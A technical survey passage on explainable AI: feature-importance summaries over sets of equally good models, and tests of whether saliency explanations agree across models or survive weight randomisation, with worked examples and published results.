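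The argument is short and follows almost directly from its premise, but it shows that the problem arises whenever two models have opposite orders, even without exact copies or linear models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

The right explanation depends on what one wants to explain. A bank explaining a refusal has to describe the model it used, so x₁ is the right answer if that model has a = 0.9. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease is asking about the task, so her answer should hold for every good model, regardless of its value of a. Several methods summarise the set of good models. The table applies three kinds of summary to the copied column, using each column's weight as its importance and letting a take any value from 0 to 1.

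| What is described | x₁ | x₂ | Both columns together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with a = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The range over all good models | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| The average over evenly spread values of a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The order on which all good models agree | None | None | – |

The models all rely on the pair of columns but have nothing in common in how they use each column, so a list of individual scores hides their agreement.

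Caraker and colleagues recommend the average in the third row. They train perhaps 25 models, average the SHAP scores, and report a tie when the average difference between two features is small compared with its variation across models. If each model had a = 0.9 or a = 0.1 with equal probability, they would count x₁ as more important only if it came first in at least 18 of the 25. The tie is a sound conclusion about the task, but it would misdescribe the bank's model.

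### Ranges and distributions

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed the range as a summary and called it model class reliance. They first define how much a single model relies on a feature:

MR(f) = (expected error when the feature is scrambled) / (expected error normally)

Scrambling replaces the feature's value with one from another case chosen at random, so it carries no information about the outcome. A model reliance (MR) of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and an MR of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest MR across the Rashomon set.

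Suppose the outcome in the copied-column example is x₁ plus random noise, where x₁ has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5. With squared error, scrambling x₁ raises the error from 0.5 to 0.5 + 2a², so MR is 1 + 4a². That is 4.24 for a = 0.9 and 1.04 for a = 0.1. Over all good models, MR ranges from 1 to 5 for each column. But scrambling both columns together gives an MR of 5 for every model. MR is also defined for groups of features, so a researcher who suspects that two columns duplicate each other can test them as one.

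A range doesn't show how the features trade off. Both columns have a lower limit of 1, so a model here can do without either column, but not both. Plotting every good model as a point, with one axis for each feature, would show this trade-off. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists such point clouds, along with ranges and distributions, as ways to report importance across a Rashomon set.

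The range also depends on which models the researcher allows. If a could be any number, weights of 10 and −9 would fit the data perfectly too, and the range would have no upper limit. Fisher and colleagues want the range to reflect "the nature of the prediction problem itself", but it also reflects the chosen class of models. They show how to calculate it for linear and kernel-based models and leave neural networks as an open problem.

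They used the range to study COMPAS, a commercial system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending and whose workings are secret. They examined how much any model that predicts the COMPAS score well could rely on race, sex or unmeasured stand-ins for them, and concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. The copied column shows why they needed this assumption.

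Ranges can also change a lot with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) took a dataset of 124 cases and resampled it 500 times with replacement. The number of good models per resample varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature essential. Two researchers using the same method on slightly different samples could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a feature is essential.

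Their alternative replaces the range with a distribution that covers the resamples as well as the models:

1. Resample the data many times.
2. Find all the good models for each resample.
3. For each resample, calculate the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most k.
4. Average these shares over the resamples, and repeat for every value of k.

The result shows which importance values are common among good models and which are rare. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method for its much steadier estimates. Donnelly and colleagues applied it to the amount of HIV in patients' cells and identified a gene, LINC00486, that researchers had not previously studied in connection with the virus.

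Resampling does not help with a copied column, because x₂ equals x₁ in every resample. The distribution of x₁'s weight, a, would still run from 0 to 1, and its shape would depend on how one counts models. If all values of a count equally, half of the models give x₁ less than half the weight. If someone describes the same models by writing a as b² and counts all values of b equally, 71% of them give x₁ less than half the weight.

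Donnelly and colleagues link their distribution to the real process behind the data by assuming that models with nearly the right error also have nearly the right feature importance. Copied columns violate this assumption. If only x₁ affects the outcome and x₂ is a copy of it, a model that uses only x₂ has exactly the same error as one that uses only x₁, but the wrong feature importance. The same caution applies to the gene, because a method based on good predictions cannot distinguish a gene that matters from another that is always active along with it.

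Finding every good model also takes a lot of computation, but a subset may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings based on the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On a banking dataset, the ranking from the best tree had a τ of −0.22 with the ranking from 10,000 trees, slightly worse than random. The ranking from the best 100 trees had a τ of 0.64 and the same top five features as the ranking from 10,000.

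That comparison scores a feature by removing it and measuring how much worse the best trees become. In the copied-column example, both features would score zero, because the trees can always use the other column instead. A zero here means that a feature is replaceable, so dropping every feature with that score would be a mistake.

### What all the good models agree on

One can keep only the statements that hold for every good model, instead of summarising the disagreement. *Doctor Rashomon* describes a 2023 method by Laberge and colleagues that identifies features consistently more important than others across the Rashomon set. This gives a partial ranking, with some pairs of features left unordered.

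Suppose the copied-column model also has a third, unrelated feature x₃ with a fixed weight of 2. Every good model ranks x₃ above x₁ and x₂, so the method can report that with confidence while leaving the two copies unordered. If the weight of x₃ is only 0.05, no pair has an agreed order, because the model with a = 0 ranks x₂ first, x₃ second and x₁ third, and the model with a = 1 reverses that order. Yet the two columns together have 20 times the weight of x₃ in every model. Requiring all models to agree makes the statements reliable, but it can miss an obvious fact when features duplicate each other. Loosening the accuracy tolerance can only remove statements, because each added model may be an exception.

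In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) average explanations across image classifiers. They used 81 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 85 networks fine-tuned to recognise bird species. They explained each network's prediction with LIME or SmoothGrad, rescaled the heat maps so that no network dominated, and averaged them. Each network's consensus score is the similarity between its own map and the average.

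The averaged map matched the object's outline much better than the individual maps did. Networks with higher consensus scores also tended to be more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that 15 networks are enough for practical use and that five may work.

The match with the object's outline shows that the networks' evidence lies mostly on the object, even though each map highlights different parts of it. But some of the improvement could come from averaging out noise in the explanation method, and from LIME scoring whole image regions, which often follow visible edges. The bird networks also all started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they are not fully independent.

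Despite the link with accuracy, an accurate model can have an atypical explanation. For a committee of two copied-column models, with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1, Li and colleagues' formula for LIME gives both columns the same consensus value. Each model's similarity to that consensus is 0.78. A third model with a = 0.5 would score 1.00, although all three are equally accurate on the data.

### Training models to agree

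All of these methods take the models as given. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, change the models instead. Their explanation ensemble consists of several networks that train side by side with different seeds or data orders. A small extra network, the discriminator, tries to guess which of them an explanation came from. The loss that the networks minimise is

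loss = Σᵢ (prediction error of network i) − β × Σᵢ (discriminator's error on network i's explanations)

where β sets the balance between the two aims. The networks therefore train to predict well and also to make their explanations hard to tell apart. Training alternates between updating the networks and updating the discriminator, and the ensemble's output is the average of its members' outputs.

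Watson and colleagues tested this on six tasks with medical and biological data, comparing separately trained ensembles with the consistency score from their earlier work. On hospital records, consistency rose from 0.02 to 0.10, an increase of 315%. But at 0.10, a classifier could still identify which ensemble an explanation came from about 95% of the time, down from 99%. Consistency improved more on a small breast-cancer dataset, from 0.12 to 0.45, which corresponds to a fall in the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 78%.

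Swamy also found that training can make explanations more consistent even when it isn't designed to. She expanded the training data with student records slightly altered to mislead the network. Networks trained this way were just as accurate, and their explanations used fewer features and varied less between seeds.

Such explanations can be faithful to the new models, because the models have changed. Watson and colleagues hope that the ensemble will learn to ignore spurious features and keep those useful to every member, but agreement alone cannot ensure this. In the copied-column example, the discriminator would fail equally whether every network had a = 0.5 or every network had a = 0.9. Members of one ensemble could all rely on x₁ and members of another on x₂, with perfect agreement within each ensemble.

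## Can a test demand agreement only where the reasoning is alike?

Agreement tests go wrong when two models reach the same answer for different reasons, because faithful explanations should then differ. A test could avoid this by expecting similar explanations only where the reasoning is alike, but that requires a measure of reasoning that doesn't depend on the explanations themselves. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* accepts that equal predictions don't show whether two models reason alike, but it then judges this by comparing their SHAP rankings. That may be reasonable for someone who already trusts SHAP, but it can't test whether SHAP's explanations are faithful.

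### Comparing activations

An early attempt used activations, the numbers that a network's hidden units produce as it processes an input. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, argued that activations reveal more of the reasoning than the final prediction does. Their score, rationale consistency, compares two distances for each text xᵢ and each pair of models f and g:

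aᵢ = distance between the activations of f and g on xᵢ

eᵢ = distance between the explanations of f and g on xᵢ

rationale consistency = Spearman's correlation between the aᵢ and the eᵢ

Both distances use absolute differences. A method can score well even if its explanations vary a lot between models, as long as they vary most where the activations vary most.

Atanasova and colleagues tested a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word) and BERT. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. For each task and kind of network, they trained five models with different seeds and left five more untrained, with random weights. They included the untrained models to get pairs of models whose reasoning was sure to differ. On the first task, the trained BERT models had an F1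 score of 0.89 and the untrained ones 0.17.

The table gives the rationale consistency of four methods and of random scores.

| Model | Texts | Gradient | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentence pairs | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| BERT | Tweets | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
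| CNN | Sentence pairs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| CNN | Tweets | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Sentence pairs | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

No method was best throughout. Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion did best for the LSTM on every task, but in their figures it leads only on film reviews. These networks represent each word by a long list of numbers, so a gradient method has to combine many gradients into one score per word. How the gradients were combined mattered more than the choice of method. For the CNN on sentence pairs, gradient times input scored 0.82 when they took the Euclidean length of the resulting list and 0.14 when they took its average, in which positive and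 negative values cancel.

### Units have no common order

It isn't clear that activation distance measures reasoning. Atanasova and colleagues describe the activations as averaged across layers and units. If they are averaged before they are compared, nearly all the information is lost, and two networks with the same average activity would count as reasoning alike. Comparing them unit by unit works only if each unit has the same role in both networks, which is generally not true of networks trained separately.

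Two networks can perform the same calculation but have different activations because their hidden units are in a different order. For example, networks A and B each have two hidden units and take inputs that are never negative. In A, the units hold x₁ and x₂, and the output is h₁ + 2h₂. In B, they hold x₂ and x₁, and the output is 2h₁ + h₂. Both compute x₁ + 2x₂, but for the input (3, 0) the activations are (3, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B, a distance of 4.2. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and nothing in training from scratch favours one of them.

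Networks can also have identical activations and use them differently. Suppose two networks both have hidden units h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, but one outputs h₁ and the other outputs h₂. For the input (3, 3), their activations and outputs are the same, but a faithful explanation would attribute the output to x₁ in one network and to x₂ in the other. The copied column raises the same problem one layer earlier.

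The ordering problem is less serious for BERT. Its fine-tuned copies start from the same pretrained weights, so a unit in one copy probably still has much the same function as its counterpart in another. The CNNs and LSTMs share only their initial word representations. If rationale consistency mainly reflected similar reasoning, we would expect the clearest results for BERT, but the CNNs have the highest correlations and BERT has mostly low ones. The architectures differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that rationale consistency reflects something else. The correlations could, for example, come from the size of the activations and attribution scores. A text full of strong words may make both large in both networks. Both distances would then tend to be large for that text and small for a bland one, even if the two networks had nothing in common.

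Some measures of similarity ignore the order of the units. The best known is probably centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. It compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average,

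CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the columns of Y only moves entries around, so the sums stay the same, and the networks can even have different numbers of units. Canonical correlation analysis ignores order as well, along with any other reversible linear mixing of the units. Procrustes analysis rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance.

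CKA gives one score for a pair of networks, but rationale consistency requires a score for each text. A researcher could get one by listing, for each network, how similar the text's activations are to those of every other text, and then comparing the two lists. Networks A and B would have identical lists, as they should. But comparing activations alone can't detect when two networks use the same hidden units differently, so the test could still penalize a faithful method.

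Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, replaced activations with attention weights, averaged over a model's layers. Attention weights belong to words rather than to hidden units, which largely avoids the ordering problem. But researchers dispute whether attention weights reflect a model's reasoning. The test is also circular for one of the five methods they compared, because that method uses the attention weights as its explanation. It got near-perfect consistency, as it would on almost any model, because the test compares differences in attention with themselves.

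### Trained and untrained networks in one pool

Including untrained networks makes a high correlation easy to get. The formula for rationale consistency describes one pair of models, but the published significance levels for film reviews imply roughly 1,800 to 2,400 comparisons. The test set has only 199 reviews, so each correlation must pool about nine to twelve pairs of models.

Suppose that half the comparisons in such a pool involve two trained networks and half involve a trained and an untrained one, and that both distances are always larger in the mixed half but are unrelated within each half. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the average rank is 0.25 in the trained half and 0.75 in the mixed half. The variance between the halves is 1/16, the total variance is 1/12, and Spearman's correlation is the ratio of the two, 0.75. An explanation method that only distinguished trained networks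 from untrained ones would get this score. Of the 81 correlations that Atanasova and colleagues report for real explanation methods, only five are higher, all for the CNN on sentence pairs.

The real pools may have a different mix, so 0.75 illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size. Computing the correlation separately for pairs of trained networks would remove the problem. The random scores in the table do not reveal this problem because they do not depend on whether a network is trained.

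For the CNN on film reviews, random scores have a rationale consistency of 0.43. Random scores contain no information about any network, so the correlation must come from the reviews, perhaps from their length, which could affect both distances. Two of the gradient variants scored below 0.43, and the best method's 0.59 is much less impressive than it would be if random scores had a consistency of zero.

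*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* divides measures of faithfulness into three choices: which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The scheme is for tests of a single fixed model, but it is useful here too. The 0.75 comes from pooling two very different kinds of comparison in one ranking, so a better measure of activation distance would not correct it.

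### One model, pairs of texts

Atanasova and colleagues applied the same idea to stability. Their dataset consistency measure uses a single model and, for pairs of texts xᵢ and xⱼ, correlates the distance between the model's activations with the distance between its explanations. Each unit is compared with itself, so the ordering problem does not arise. Agarwal and colleagues later used activations similarly, dividing changes in an explanation by changes in the model's internal values.

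There are too many possible pairs to compare them all, so Atanasova and colleagues used the 2,000 pairs of texts with the most words in common and 2,000 others. The correlations were low to moderate, at most 0.43. For BERT on film reviews, only LIME (0.24) beat random scores (0.13). For the CNN on tweets, no method exceeded 0.05. Shapley sampling had a correlation of −0.43 for the CNN on film reviews, so texts with more similar activations tended to get less similar explanations.

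As with the same-label score, these low figures don't show that the explanations were unfaithful, because correct explanations of different texts often have little in common. Rationale consistency avoids this problem because it compares explanations of the same text, but its own main defect is one that the score behind these figures avoids.

### Swapping nouns and shrinking models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, constructed cases in which the reasoning ought to stay the same, without trying to measure it. Their models predict the next word of a text. To isolate one aspect of that prediction, they replaced each model's final layer with one trained to predict only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine.

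The input consistency test swapped nouns in a sentence template without changing number or gender. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" became "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and both lead to "she". The model consistency test used distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A 16-layer transformer (the type of network used in BERT) was reduced to four layers, and an LSTM and a QRNN, a faster type of recurrent network, each lost one layer. Both versions' predictions were then explained for the same text.

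The table gives the average Pearson correlation between explanations on the template sentences. It covers cases where the model predicted the expected number and, for gender, cases where it predicted a feminine pronoun.

| Model | Method | Nouns swapped, number | Nouns swapped, gender | Model distilled, number | Model distilled, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
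| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| QRNN | Gradient | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| QRNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Transformer | Gradient | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

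SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the transformer and the least consistent for the QRNN, so a ranking of methods from one architecture doesn't carry over to another. Ding and Koehn also varied the transformer's depth, width and other settings to see which affect the quality of its explanations. They found no clear pattern and recommend testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

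Swapping nouns is a sensible way to keep the reasoning similar, but the similarity is a human judgement about grammar. "Nun" and "woman" are both feminine, but a language model may have met "nun" mostly in religious texts and may get the gender from different associations. A faithful method would then score the words differently. Still, the model's reasoning cannot explain why SmoothGrad gets 0.18 on the QRNN and plain gradients get 0.57 on the same sentences, since that reasoning is the same for both methods.

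Distillation is a weaker guarantee that two models reason alike. The small model learns to reproduce the large model's outputs, so inferring that it reasons the same way requires the model assumption that these tests were meant to avoid. A four-layer model can't carry out all the steps of a sixteen-layer model in the same way. Ding and Koehn also checked whether explanations gave the highest score to a noun that matches the prediction, such as a feminine noun when the model predicts "she". With Integrated Gradients on the gender sentences, the QRNN's explanations passed in 77% of cases before distillation and 97% afterwards. This suggests that either the smaller QRNN relied on the matching noun more often or the method described it better. If the model changed, low agreement between the two versions doesn't count against the explanation method.

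The same check produced a case where consistent explanations ranked the wrong words first. The QRNN predicted a feminine pronoun after "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because", but plain gradients ranked the masculine noun above the feminine one. Replacing the nouns with "aunt" and "groom" left the ranking roughly the same, and it was still wrong. On the gender sentences, plain gradients had the highest input consistency of the three methods for the QRNN but ranked the matching noun first in only 24% of cases, when chance would give 50%. SmoothGrad was the least consistent and got 79% right. "Wrong" here means contrary to what people expect, and the QRNN might use masculine nouns in some unexpected way. But choosing a method by input consistency alone would have meant choosing the one whose explanations least often matched what people expect.

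### Requiring different answers to have different explanations

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) added the requirement that explanations should differ when models contradict each other. They divided a set of labelled images into five parts and trained five networks, leaving a different part out of each network's training data. For every image, they compared the explanation from the network that had not trained on it with those from the four that had. They measured the distance between two explanations as 1 minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation.

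They sorted these distances into two groups. One contains the cases in which both networks classified the image correctly, and the other those in which only one did. They ignored images that both got wrong. Two scores follow:

- Mean generalisability (MeGe) is 1/(1 + the average distance when both networks are right). It rewards explanations that stay the same whether or not the network trained on the image.
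- Relative consistency (ReCo) measures how well a single cut-off distance separates the two groups. It is 1 if explanations are always further apart when the networks contradict each other, and 0 if the distances do not distinguish the groups at all.

ReCo requires explanations to agree more when both networks are right than when one is wrong, but the agreement doesn't have to be high. This makes it harder to satisfy with explanations that never change. In tests on 50 ImageNet classes, multiplying gradients by the input raised MeGe from 0.40 to 0.50 but lowered ReCo from 0.20 to 0.17. Fel and colleagues attribute the higher MeGe to the image, which is the same in both explanations and dominates the product. SmoothGrad's ReCo was 0.02, while RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the prediction, got 0.59.

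MeGe is useful only for ranking methods. With distances between 0 and 1, its formula can't give less than 0.5, but Fel and colleagues report values as low as 0.30, so they must have scaled the distances in some further way.

ReCo assumes that contradictory predictions need different explanations, a rule that *Sparks of Explainability* later repeated. The rule is too strict for feature attributions, as the example of the slang word "sick" showed. A good score could also result from image difficulty, because networks contradict each other mostly on difficult images, and explanations of those images may vary more whatever the networks predict. Comparing agreeing and disagreeing pairs of networks on the same image would separate the effect of contradiction from that of difficulty.

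Both scores depend on the networks as well as the explanation method. When Fel and colleagues added noise to the networks' weights or mislabelled some of the training images, MeGe and ReCo fell for all the methods. They also tried 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. On CIFAR-10, these were about as accurate as ordinary networks, but ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.11 to 0.60 for Integrated Gradients. It fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM++, which builds its heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. A low score may therefore be a reason to change the network rather than the explanation method.

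### Changing parts of one network

Some later tests change a single network in controlled ways instead of training others. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) compares heat maps from pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. Networks pruned from the same original keep its units in the same order, and probably keep more of its reasoning than retrained networks would. The study also tests whether agreement is informative by correlating it with the accuracy of the predictions for each image.

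In 2025, Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposed that whatever affects a prediction most should also affect its explanation most. To test this, Tan divides an image into 15 to 20 regions and hides random combinations of them 5,000 times. For each combination i, the test records ΔPᵢ, the change in the model's confidence, and rᵢ, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. It then adds up two totals for each region k:

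prediction total = Σᵢ (1 − ΔPᵢ) × Mᵢₖ

explanation total = Σᵢ rᵢ × Mᵢₖ

where Mᵢₖ is 1 if region k stayed visible and 0 if it was hidden. Sensitivity consistency is Spearman's correlation between the two lists of totals. A second version of the test switches off groups of weights instead of regions. It compares a network with damaged copies of itself, so it needs no matching of units.

On handwritten digits, nearly all the methods averaged above 0.6 when Tan hid regions, and random explanations averaged about zero. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.61 to −0.01, and DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.35. Switching off weights instead gave lower scores, between 0.14 and 0.32 even on the digits. Tan acknowledges that images with hidden regions may be unlike anything the network has learned to classify, which makes the network's response to them hard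 to interpret.

Tan's test no longer assumes that equal predictions come from equal reasoning, but it does assume that predictions and explanations should change together, which can also be false. For the linear model 2x₁ + 3x₂, the gradient is (2, 3) for every input. Hiding a feature changes the prediction but not the gradient, even though the gradient describes the model's sensitivity exactly. Conversely, hiding one of two dogs in a photograph may not change the model's confidence in the label "dog", but a faithful heat map has to change because half of the evidence is gone.

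## Can explanations agree and still misdescribe the model?

An explanation method that ignores the model can pass every agreement test. For example, a method that always highlights the first word of a text gives any two models identical explanations. Top-k overlap, cosine similarity and the consistency score of Watson and colleagues are then all 1, although these scores contain no information about either model.

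Nobody would use that method, and anyone who compared its explanations of a few different texts would notice the problem. The problem is harder to notice with an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. If someone presented its output as heat maps, the maps would vary from picture to picture and follow the outlines of objects, but they would be the same for every model. Comparing maps of different pictures, as *AtomEx* does to set its chance level, would make this agreement look genuine. Detecting the problem requires changing the model and checking whether the map changes.

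### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made that change and found that some widely used methods behave much like edge detectors. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input. After each stage, they compared the new heat maps with the originals.

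Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU as it works backward through the network. Its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also hardly changed. In the study of heart recordings, however, Guided GradCAM had the lowest agreement between retrained networks, so a method's behaviour on photographs may not carry over to other data.

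Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's layers in stages. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages. The rank correlation with the original explanation also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

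The outline remains because these methods multiply by the input. If an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, 634 of them black, and black is encoded as zero, gradient times input gives those 634 pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. As long as none of the gradients at the other 150 pixels is exactly zero, those pixels have the 150 largest scores by absolute value for every network, trained or not, so the top-150 overlap between any two networks is 1.

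Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images at random, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network with shuffled labels did no better than guessing on new images. Its Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations.

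### Is a similar map always a fault?

A faithful method can also produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in the standard digit images. A random network responds to the digit because the image contains nothing else, and a trained network uses the digit too, so a correct map of either network would highlight it.

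They therefore designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should respond to different things. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed similar tests on altered digits. So guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but on an ordinary photograph with one central object, a user cannot tell from the map whether it does.

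Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The first is that noise gets the best score, because the score rises as the maps before and after randomisation become less similar, and two unrelated random maps are the least similar of all. They prove this for structural similarity, provided the maps are not negatively correlated. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Pure noise fails every agreement test, and the constant method fails this one, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

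The second problem is that randomising only the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. Suppose the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part and g the upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the output, whether g is trained or random, so a faithful explanation must give it a low score both times. Large outputs of φ also tend to stay influential when g is randomised. If there are equal numbers of large and small values, and the large ones are at least five times the small ones, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the small ones only about a 6% chance of contributing more to a unit in a random layer above.

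Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanations hardly changed, which was the right result given that correlation.

Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on the randomisation test, but they beat gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scored regions and measured the effect on the prediction. Blurred pictures are unusual inputs, so that test isn't decisive either. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation, not to rank methods that pass.

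### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. One averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of each input before comparing them, so that noise no longer makes maps look different. The other doesn't compare maps at all. It measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes when every weight is random:

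score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The revised test calculates entropy by sorting the attribution scores into bins and adding up −p log p, where p is the share of scores in each bin. Pure noise has about the same entropy for the trained and random networks, so it scores about zero instead of getting the best score. A method that gives the same explanation for both networks also scores zero, provided its attribution scores are not all equal. But the test assumes that a random network should have a more disordered explanation, which need not be true of every network. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

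Researchers still use versions of the original test, and how they run it affects the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes the network from the output to the input but keeps the pretrained values of several learned parts. In a vision transformer, these include the weights that determine which parts of the image attend to which, so even the final stage of the test doesn't use a fully random network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran the test on two networks with the same architecture, one pretrained and one trained from scratch. Explanations of the pretrained network degraded more, so the result depends on the network as well as the explanation method.

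The similarity measure matters too. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a network for medical images that produces its own heat maps. The top-10% overlap between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.109, when chance would give 0.10, so the most important regions had changed almost completely. But the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Smooth maps without negative scores all have a high cosine similarity. For example, adding 1 to every score in (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which raises the cosine from 0 to 0.8.

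A clear pass on a randomisation check can also be easy to get. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains bird and aircraft classifiers by scoring how much each part of a picture favours one class over another. When it replaced the classifiers' class prototypes, the learned reference points for each class, with random ones, accuracy fell from about 92% to 1.5% and the rank correlation between explanations fell from 1 to 0. Scores that compare classes depend directly on the prototypes, so this result is unsurprising. As Sarpong and Commey say, randomisation checks are necessary but not sufficient.

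### "Untrained" text classifiers

Zafar and colleagues compared how well explanations agree between trained models with how well they agree between a trained model and a randomised one. They used four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession. Each classifier had a pretrained encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, followed by two new layers that turn those numbers into a class. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller distilled version of each, giving 16 pairings of dataset and encoder.

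For each pairing, they trained two classifiers whose new layers started from different random weights. The two classifiers gave the same prediction on 88% to 98% of the test texts. They made a third, "untrained" classifier by randomising the new layers in a copy of the first. The table gives the average Jaccard score for the top 25% of tokens, as a percentage. Two unrelated rankings of the tokens in a long text would score about 14.

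| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" | Pairings where the two scores are within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

A trained model's gradient explanations agreed as much with those of an "untrained" model as with those of another trained model. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the trained and "untrained" models had the same top eight tokens, including a comma and a full stop. By contrast, two trained models that both judged a sentence about a "suspense yarn" to be positive shared only two of their top six tokens.

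The score of 69 means we can't conclude from the score of 68 that the explanations reflect something both models learned about the task. But it doesn't show that gradients don't depend on the model, because the "untrained" model is mostly trained. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top and kept the first classifier's encoder, which contains nearly all the weights.

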